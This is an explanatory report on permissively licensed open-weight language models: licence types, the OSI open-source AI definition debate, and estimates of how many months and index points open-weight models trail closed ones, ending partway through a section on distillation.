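# Permissively licensed open-weight language models and the gap with closed commercial systems

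## What are open-weight models and permissive licences?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. What it writes depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The largest models have trillions of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are closed. Open-weight models include Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, GLM, from Z.ai (known as Zhipu in China), Google's Gemma, many of Alibaba's Qwen models and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo.

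The files are big. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, is 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models and stood about three months behind the best closed ones when Raschka (2026) ranked the field on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (for most purposes another word for weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It uses only about 104 billion of them at a time because its "mixture of experts" design splits the network into many parts and sends each piece of text through a few.

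### How developers make and change a model

In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs a very large amount of text through the model, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on much less data to change how it behaves. It can turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, or teach an assistant the vocabulary of insurance claims. Fine-tuning with an adapter takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small set of added numbers. People can share an adapter as a separate file, but it can't be used without the original model.

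Some changes need little or no training. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model takes up less memory but loses some accuracy. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. Distillation, by contrast, trains one model on the outputs of another. It doesn't require the other model's weights, so developers can distil closed models too.

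The model someone starts from is called the base model, and the result is called a derivative model, though not everyone counts distilled models as derivatives. Quantising or merging models requires a copy of their weights. Fine-tuning does too, unless the developer of a closed model sells it as a service on its own servers.

### Downloading weights and calling an API

A customer who uses a model through an API sends text to the provider's computers, gets text back and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at first available only this way. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model on its API on 23 October, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Moonshot kept the promise, but for those twelve days its customers had no more control over the model than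 they would have had over Claude.

Once a model's weights are released, users can run it on their own machines without dealing with its maker, or pay a third party for model hosting, which is access to a model running on the third party's machines. Users who run the model themselves pay only for hardware and electricity, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), though these costs can be substantial. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the hardware hurdle for that model brutal and gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum.

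The larger difference is that nobody can take back a downloaded copy. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, worried about cyber risk, shut off worldwide access to two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. R Street's *Model Panic* recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and that Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models. A similar order could not have disabled the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

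For the same reason, the developer cannot repair or withdraw those copies. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Cornelißen reports that the company wanted to harden the model first because it had become better at finding security holes than planned. With a closed model, Z.ai could have kept adjusting the safeguards after launch.

### What a licence does

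Having a copy of a model's weights does not necessarily mean having permission to use them. A licence is the text in which a rights holder permits others to copy, change, distribute or sell a work, and sets the conditions. Software licences rely on copyright. It is less certain that copyright covers weights, since no person wrote the numbers, and the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* takes no position on the question. Many uploaders do not choose a licence, or do not record one. In a sample of models from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights, *Open Source AI Discovery* found that 58% had an "unknown" licence. The two most common licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, together accounted for 28%.

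MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which allow any use, including commercial use, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Programmers have relied on both for decades. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence. In June 2026, AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* listed Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and OpenAI's gpt-oss under Apache 2.0.

A threshold licence is free until the user passes a set size, then adds conditions. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* uses much of the MIT licence's wording, but a company that sells model hosting and, together with its affiliates, takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

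A use-restricted licence forbids certain uses or users, whatever their size. MiniMax M2.7, from another Chinese developer, has such a licence. According to BestHub's summary, it allows free use for personal development, self-hosted coding and non-profit or academic research. This doesn't cover selling a product built on M2.7, whether the seller is a two-person start-up or a large bank.

The boundaries between these classes are not always sharp. In 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added sentence, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Stef asked for opinions on the sentence in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to an Open Source Initiative mailing list, and noted that some people online considered it an extra restriction incompatible with open source. K2 belongs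 with the threshold licences, though only narrowly, because the requirement starts at a set size.

Marketing language does little to show which open-weight models have permissive licences. Amazon (2026) accurately introduced Ergo as a "fully open-weights model", but that description doesn't specify the terms of use. Ergo comes under a licence that Amazon wrote for it.

### Open weights and open source

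Journalists and companies often call all of these models "open source", over the objections of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. In October 2024 the OSI published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which says an open-source system's terms must grant four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

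Permission alone is not enough for that. A person who may modify a program but has only the compiled version, the ones and zeros that the machine runs, cannot do much with the right. So the software definition requires the source code, as the "preferred form" for making modifications, and the Open Source Initiative had to decide what the equivalent is for a machine-learning system. It settled on these elements:

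- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That includes where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, with a list of what is publicly available or for sale and where to get it.
- **Code.** The developer must publish the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under licences that the OSI has approved.
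- **Parameters.** The developer must publish the weights, on terms that the OSI has approved.

The developer does not always have to share the data itself. Under the OSI's FAQ, the developer must share any data that others may reshare, but need only give directions to data that others can inspect or buy. If nobody may lawfully share the data, as with patient records, the developer must describe it thoroughly enough for another hospital to assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own files.

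Few well-known models meet this standard. When volunteers tried the definition out, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mixtral had an acceptable licence, Apache 2.0, but its developer, Mistral, had not released the data and training code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires, although a Swiss public consortium has published a national model with weights, data and training code.

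The missing parts matter most to people who want to know why a model behaves as it does. Researchers working with Olmo, a model from the American institute Ai2, inserted new facts into the training data and tracked how the model memorised and forgot them. The Open Source Initiative cites the experiment as one that is possible only with a fully open release. With the weights alone, an outsider can test a model's answers and examine its internal activity, but cannot check either against the training data.

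### The dispute over the definition

Critics have attacked the definition from both sides. A contributor to the OSI's forum argues in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]* that it is too lax. The contributor says that if every working copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, anyone with the source code could compile a new one, whereas no outsider could rebuild Llama's weights without the training data if every copy were lost. The contributor therefore considers a model released without its training data "open weights" at best.

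The Open Source Initiative replies that training data is not source code. Training runs are hard to repeat even for the people who did them, and developers who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to the original data. Requiring all the data would also limit open source AI to models trained on freely shareable data, which would exclude most medical AI.

Others push that reply further than the OSI does. They argue that if people modify models by fine-tuning them, the weights and fine-tuning code are already the preferred form for modification, and a permissively licensed open-weight model deserves to be called open source. But cost proves little here, since a compiled program would not count as source code even if compiling it were very expensive. Whether the weights are the preferred form depends largely on the modification. An engineer who wants to change a model's tone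 or teach it a new task would ask for the weights. An engineer who wants to remove a set of pirated books from its training, or find out whether they were ever there, needs the data or a very good account of it. The OSI's compromise serves the second engineer tolerably, but it satisfies neither side of the debate.

There is also disagreement about who decides what counts as open source. In *Open Source When We Say So*, a lawyer's commentary, Mitchell (2024) points out that the definition requires terms to be "OSI-approved", which makes the OSI a gatekeeper. The OSI has said that it will review only legal documents and will not certify individual systems, which partly answers the objection.

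OpenForum Europe argues in its *OFE Statement on the Release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that whether something is open source has always had a yes-or-no answer. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, describes a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data, somewhere in the middle. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a label needs a cut-off even when what developers publish varies by degrees.

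In 2026 the OSI has been more favourable to open-weight models than its definition might suggest, though it still does not call them open source AI. In its September post, it says that they have advantages over closed models, including that users can choose where to run them and fine-tune them on private data, and that they give users some of the four freedoms to a limited degree. The Open Source Initiative's August post, *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not make them open source AI. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, published the same month, the OSI's executive director, O'Brien (2026), defended both open weights and open source AI against restrictions under discussion in Washington.

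### Capability and licence are separate questions

A licence is a text file distributed with the weights. It doesn't affect what the model can do, and a developer can put any licence on any model. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 under its own licence in August. Z.ai's licence permits commercial use and fine-tuning but, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), requires a security review of any organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that wants to offer the model to outside customers.

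GLM-5.3 is much stronger than GLM-5.2. On Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scores 28.3 to GLM-5.2's 4.6, according to figures Cornelißen takes from Z.ai's model card. On ExploitBench, which tests turning software flaws into working attacks, it scores 54.4 to GLM-5.2's 24.4. A company that insists on an MIT licence therefore gives up a great deal of capability to avoid a clause that would never apply to any but the very largest firms. The permissively licensed GLM-5.2 was still competitive when it appeared. R Street put it within one percentage point of the leading American models, at about a fifth of the price.

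## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

R Street's finding that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of the leading American models is an example of a score gap, the difference on a given day between the scores of the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same test or index. The other common measure is the time gap, which is how long ago closed models first reached the level that the best open-weight model has now. If the best open-weight model scores 50 today and the first closed model to score 50 came out in March, the time gap runs from March to today.

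The score gap and the time gap often move separately. When a laboratory releases a much better closed model, the score gap jumps that day, but the time gap grows by only one day, because the date when closed models passed the best open-weight score hasn't changed. When closed models' scores have stayed flat for a few months, an open-weight model that gains only a point or two can shorten the time gap by that whole period.

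### Epoch AI's method

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, estimated both gaps using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single scale of model capability. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The units mean little by themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so closed models took about fourteen months to gain 20 points.

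For the time gap, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and did the following:

1. It picked the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already released.
2. It compared that model with the models that had held the overall record at earlier dates.
3. It found the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
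4. It counted the days since that date.

The estimate is the average of these daily counts. The main difficulty is determining what counts as "significantly", because ECI scores are uncertain. A somewhat different set of benchmark results would have produced somewhat different scores. To measure this uncertainty, Epoch AI used a bootstrap. It drew results at random from its full collection with replacement, so some results appeared several times in the new collection and others not at all. It then refitted the whole index to the new collection and repeated the procedure.

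Each round gives every model a new score, and Epoch AI compares two models only within the same round. If a round inflates the scores of all recent models, it inflates both scores being compared, and the shared error cancels. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of the rounds.

The time gap averaged four months by this method. The score gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Calculating the score gap doesn't require the 5% rule, because the gap is the difference between the two records on each day.

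The 5% rule makes it easy for an open-weight model to count as matching a closed one. Even a model that loses to GPT-5 in nine rounds out of ten counts as its equal. Greater uncertainty in the scores makes matching easier still, because a weaker model is then more likely to win one round in twenty. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own ECI score to be strictly higher, the gap grew to six months. Four months is therefore near the low end of the range consistent with the data, and six is the better single estimate.

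In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap for the period since January 2023 at three months and about 7 points. The gap has since grown slightly on this measure, but the choice of rule changes the estimate much more.

### A worked example: 20 April 2026

On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60 on the ECI. It took the open-weight record from Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which had come out thirteen days earlier and scores 149.94. These are the closed models that matter for dating the two:

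| Closed model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |

Under the strict rule, K2.6 scores above both GPT-5 models but below Gemini 3 Pro. Its time gap on 20 April is therefore 153 days, or five months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release on 18 November. GLM-5.1 scores 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its gap is 256 days, or almost eight and a half months, counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August.

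The 1.66-point difference between K2.6 and GLM-5.1 makes a 103-day difference in their lag because the best closed-model score barely rose between August and November. A model scoring just below that plateau is matched to the date it began, and one scoring just above it to the date it ended. Measuring the gap in points avoids this jump. On 20 April the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, 6.1 points ahead of K2.6 and 7.8 ahead of GLM-5.1.

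The gap may be longer for a company that accepts only permissive licences. Willison (2025) described the modified MIT licence of K2.6's predecessors, Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking, as "not quite open source". If K2.6 has the same licence, and GLM-5.1 has the plain MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, then the best model such a company could use on 20 April was GLM-5.1, and the time gap was eight and a half months instead of five.

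Both conditions need checking before anyone relies on the example. Epoch AI's table lists Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking as "restricted use" but K2.6 as "unrestricted", and it has no licence label for GLM-5.1. If K2.6 is counted as unrestricted, requiring a permissive licence adds nothing to the lag on that date. If the extra sentence in its MIT licence is counted as a restriction, the requirement adds three and a half months.

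The penalty also depends on the strict rule. GLM-5.1 is so close to GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro that it would almost certainly beat each of them in more than 5% of the bootstrap rounds. Under the 5% rule, its time gap would then start no earlier than Gemini 3 Pro's release and would be at most five months. K2.6's gap might also shrink, because it trails Gemini 3 Pro by less than 2 points and GPT-5.2 Pro, from December, by 2.6. If the rule counted K2.6 as level with both, its gap would start on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released the next record-setting models, and would be 74 days.

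Another reason for caution about the 1.66-point difference between K2.6 and GLM-5.1 is that Epoch AI refits the index as new results come in, which changes the scores of old models. The original Kimi K2 scored 134.84 in the October 2025 table and 140.60 in the May 2026 table, a change more than three times as large as that difference. It is safe to conclude that restricting the choice to permissive licences can add months to the time gap, but the figure for any particular day is uncertain.

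### The gap since 2023

The table below applies the strict comparison to earlier dates, using scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Each row shows the position on the day a record-setting open-weight model was released, except the first, which shows it on 22 June 2023, when the company MosaicML released its open-weight model MPT-30B.

| Date | Best open-weight model (ECI) | Best closed model (ECI) | Score gap | Days since a closed model first scored higher |
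|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | LLaMA-65B (109.32) | GPT-4 (125.96) | 16.6 | at least 100 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B (129.05) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00) | 1.0 | 33 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (133.13) | o1 (142.83) | 9.7 | 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.86) | o1 (142.83) | 3.0 | 34 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (145.81) | o3-pro (148.13) | 2.3 | 100 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.45) | 7.0 | 229 |
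| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.19) | 6.0 | 173 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.73) | 6.1 | 153 |

In 2023 the gap was large, and larger for businesses than the first row suggests, because Meta's LLaMA-65B had a non-commercial licence. Among the models that Epoch AI labels unrestricted, Falcon-40B scores 103.53 and MPT-30B scores 99.88, 22 and 26 points behind GPT-4. A company that wanted to build a product on an open-weight model in the summer of 2023 therefore had to accept a score about 6 points below LLaMA-65B's, which was already 17 points below GPT-4's.

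The 100 days in that row show how misleading a time gap can be just after a leap. GPT-4 was only 100 days old, so no open-weight model could yet be very far behind it in time. In the event it took sixteen months, until Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, for an open-weight model to pass GPT-4's score. (Epoch AI's table has no dated score for a closed model older than GPT-4, hence "at least".)

SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* describes the same early period with different tests. It takes four benchmarks from each era, scales the scores so that the era's best result on each benchmark is 100, and averages them. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2-70B, Meta's strongest open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9. At the end of that year, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B raised hopes of an open model that could match GPT-4, but OpenAI moved on to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

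By July 2024, Llama 3.1-405B had almost closed the gap on the ECI. The gap widened again within two months, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The full o1 followed in December, and DeepSeek-V3, released nine days later, scored nearly 10 points lower. Less than a month after that, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made up most of the difference. Lambert attributes this to how quickly DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, switched to reasoning models, releasing one before many American companies did.

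For most of 2025, open-weight models stayed fairly close to closed ones. Tunguz (2026) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and finds that open and closed models had similar ratings for nearly a year after R1, until GPT-5.2 and later Claude Fable 5 pulled ahead. On the ECI, closed models pulled ahead slightly earlier, with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. *How far behind are open models* (2026), a LessWrong forum post by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, finds, however, that the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

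The same team repeated its analysis using only Chinese open-weight models. The results were about the same from July 2024 onwards, with a few exceptions, but the gap was notably larger before that. The open-weight models closest to the frontier were therefore Meta's until mid-2024 and have mostly been Chinese since.

### The gap at the end of 2026

Most estimates for the second half of 2026 use the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The index combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026), Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro led the open-weight models with scores of 54. GPT-5.5 led overall with 60, and Google's and Anthropic's best models scored 57.

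GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead in June. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index, a time gap of 3.4 months. DeepSeek V4 Pro had earlier set the record for the smallest gap, 2.2 months, by matching Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison covers 324 open-weight models, but the "open frontier" in these estimates consists of only the 23 that beat every open-weight model before them.

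Kimi K3 followed in July with a score of 57, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Lambert judged that it had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, also puts the new gap at about four months, but thinks it had been more than a year before. Mozilla also estimated a four-month gap for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Estimates of the gap after K3 are much closer together than estimates for the month before, which suggests that people had been measuring it differently.

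The score gap then widened to 12 points as American companies released GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon in September and October, while Chinese developers, by 佘's account, mostly released fast and cheap "Flash" models. On 23 October, Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison gives its score as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. The gap would drop from 12 points to 3 as soon as Moonshot released the weights.

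By 4 December the score gap between open-weight and closed models was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Any figure for the gap in autumn 2026 is therefore incomplete without the week it refers to.

Intelligence Index scores from different months also can't be compared safely. K3 scored 57 in July, while K3.1 Pro, a stronger model made by training K3 further, scored 55 in October. If the gap before K3.1 Pro was 12 points and the top score was 58, no earlier open-weight model, including K3, can have scored above 46 in October. Artificial Analysis must have made the index harder in between. Differences between models on the same day are still meaningful, but a 3-point gap in July may not be equivalent to a 3-point gap in October.

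The time gap has been steadier. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, at the level closed models had reached around the beginning of September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, at the level of early June. On this measure, users who insist on an American model are a further 84 days behind.

A time gap of three months describes the progress open-weight models have already made. It does not mean that they will reach the present closed frontier in three months. Dborin used the same kind of measure in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict the day an open-weight model would catch up with closed models. Raschka happened to publish the figure of 93 days on that date.

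### The gap for permissive licences now

Neither model in Raschka's headline comparison is a safe choice for someone who wants an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo, and Kimi K3 has a threshold licence, which its successor may well share. The gap between the best permissively licensed model and closed models is harder to determine, but the available figures put bounds on it.

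GLM-5.2, which anyone can still download under the MIT licence, sets the upper limit on the gap. If it matched GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March 2026, then permissively licensed models were at most nine months behind on 3 December. Any stronger permissive release since June would make the gap smaller. The lower limit is K3.1 Pro's three months, because no permissively licensed model can be ahead of the best open-weight model.

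The lag is between three and nine months, depending mainly on the license terms of the models that K3.1 Pro overtook. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model of 17 October among them. In late October the best open-weight model of any kind was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, so every permissively licensed model was at least that far behind.

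The performance that users give up by insisting on a permissive licence has thus changed a lot within the year. In June 2026 they gave up nothing, because GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model of any kind. If K3.1 Pro has a threshold licence like K3's, the loss probably rose to at least 9 points in early November, when Moonshot released the weights, because the model had scored that far above every earlier open-weight model. The loss may change sharply from one quarter to the next as the lead passes from one developer to another.

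### Why the estimates disagree

The largest known source of disagreement among estimates of the gap is whether the benchmarks are public. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark, and they may fail to keep those questions out of the training data or repeatedly adjust the model to raise its score. The questions in a private benchmark are secret, so a high score is better evidence of general ability.

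*How far behind are open models* tests how much this matters. It uses 17 benchmarks, 8 private and 9 public, and sets thresholds on each, usually at every 5%. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. The team excluded a threshold if a model that would probably have crossed it sooner hadn't been tested on that benchmark, which left about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

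The finding fits a limitation Epoch AI notes in its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public ones. The ECI uses both public and private benchmarks, so an estimated gap of four months, and perhaps even six, is likely too low.

Some of the gap on private benchmarks may still be an artefact. People who run these benchmarks often avoid the developer's own API because using it would reveal their questions to the developer. They use third-party hosts that promise not to keep the data, but a host can make mistakes that slightly degrade a model. Two of the private benchmarks have also leaked to closed developers. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have passed through closed developers' APIs. These leaks could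 raise closed models' scores and make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Claude Opus 4.7, itself a closed model, made most of the decisions about which thresholds to accept, though the team reviewed them and overruled some.

These objections could explain some of the difference between the public and private results, but probably not all of it. WeirdML, SimpleBench and the METR time-horizon test are all private, and for each one a single independent group ran every model in the same way. The team suspects that the gap on real work is larger still, because big closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from and less reason to care about benchmarks, though it labels this as speculation.

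Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is defined. DeepSeek-R1 came out on 20 January 2025. The LessWrong team uses it as an example of a 4.3-month gap, because R1 crossed thresholds that o1-preview had first crossed on 12 September 2024. On the ECI, R1 is 34 days behind, because it scores higher than every model released before o1 on 17 December 2024. Both figures are correct. The threshold method counts every level that an open-weight model is the first of its kind to reach, including levels that closed models had reached long before. The ECI comparison uses only the model's overall score. The threshold method will therefore generally produce longer gaps from the same scores, so part of the difference between its 8 to 10 months and Epoch AI's 4 to 6 is due to the method rather than to secrecy.

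The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, estimates differ by a factor of almost three. It was three and a half months behind on the ECI. SemiAnalysis considers it a match for GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, with the two scoring 95.5 and 94.1 on its composite. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb matches it with Claude 3 Opus and gets a gap of 9.8 months, the widest in that series.

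Old benchmarks can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Once every good model scores above 90% on a test, the scores can differ only slightly, and the weaker models appear to have caught up. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, has nearly reached this point. SemiAnalysis responds by changing the tests with each era, and Artificial Analysis by revising its index, but both approaches make it harder to compare the gap across years. The ECI combines old and new benchmarks to keep a continuous scale, but this leads to the revisions described above.

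All of these estimates leave out closed models that the public cannot use. Epoch AI says that the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, competition or business, and that it scores only models with enough public results. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no score for it. The published gaps therefore understate, by an unknown amount, how far the best open-weight model is from the most advanced AI in existence. This hardly matters to customers, who cannot buy unreleased models, but it matters to a government that wants to know the full gap.

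Finally, an average hides large differences between tasks. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 30 on which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. K3 was therefore ahead of the best closed model on some tests and behind it on others, even though Moonshot had an incentive to choose benchmarks that favored K3.

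On some tests, open-weight models score almost as well as closed ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. The gap is much larger on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 46% of the puzzles and GPT-5.5 solved 79%. The same two models were 8 points apart on the Intelligence Index.

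In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's general estimate, also from May, was four months.

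## Why does the gap exist, and what changes it?

The leading closed laboratories have roughly ten times the computing power of the companies behind most strong open-weight models, yet those companies remain only months behind. An explanation of the gap has to cover both why it persists and why it is so short.

### Computing power

Developers need computing power ("compute") to run experiments, train models and serve customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most of a laboratory's compute goes to experiments, so a smaller budget limits how many ideas it can test as well as how large a model it can train.

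American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chips are less advanced. Some companies rent foreign computers through the cloud or smuggle chips in. The shortage affects customers too. Within 48 hours of Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot AI said demand was close to the limit of its computing capacity and stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, suggests that the gap may be small because performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute again. Suppose a follower has 1/r of the leader's effective compute (compute adjusted for how efficiently the laboratory uses it), and the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The follower is then log r ÷ log g years behind. If r and g are both 10, the lag is a year. If the follower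 then uses its compute three times as efficiently, r falls to 3.3 and the lag to about six months.

These numbers are illustrative, but the formula shows how a large, stable compute gap can produce a short, stable time gap. The time gap also shrinks when the leader speeds up, even if the follower's share of the leader's compute stays the same.

Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that the ratio between the laboratories' total compute budgets has stayed about the same, and that this explains the steady capability gap. The available data don't cover those budgets, only the compute used to train individual models, where the gap has grown somewhat. Training compute is also a poor predictor of an individual model's capability. DeepSeek-R1, which was 34 days behind on the ECI, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, while Epoch AI's speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that.

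### Research and its spread

A laboratory with little compute can try to use it more efficiently. DeepSeek has published influential methods for making models cheaper to train and run. Moonshot says that architectural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, and that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it would from 40 trillion with other optimisers. If those figures hold up, these improvements could explain much of K3's strength without any help from a closed model.

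Epoch AI doubts that the poorer laboratories innovate faster, because the richer ones also produce new ideas, can test whether an idea still works at large scale, and pay researchers more. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

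Copying is quicker than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of o1. Ideas spread as researchers change jobs, talk to friends and read each other's papers. Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories gain more than American companies do from building openly on one another's work.

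Leaders can also use the ideas that open developers publish. A follower who learns the method on the day a closed model comes out still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader keeps working in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy everything they needed. Borrowed ideas help explain why followers keep up, but they are unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

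### Distillation

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the follower's model can learn from a stronger one, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid to find solutions that work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. If the model solves a programming problem once in a hundred tries, the developer pays for about a hundred attempts per success, and a passed test doesn't show which steps were responsible. A teacher that solves the same problem half the time supplies a worked solution after about two attempts, and the student can learn from every token of it. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes this as turning part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper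 learning problem.

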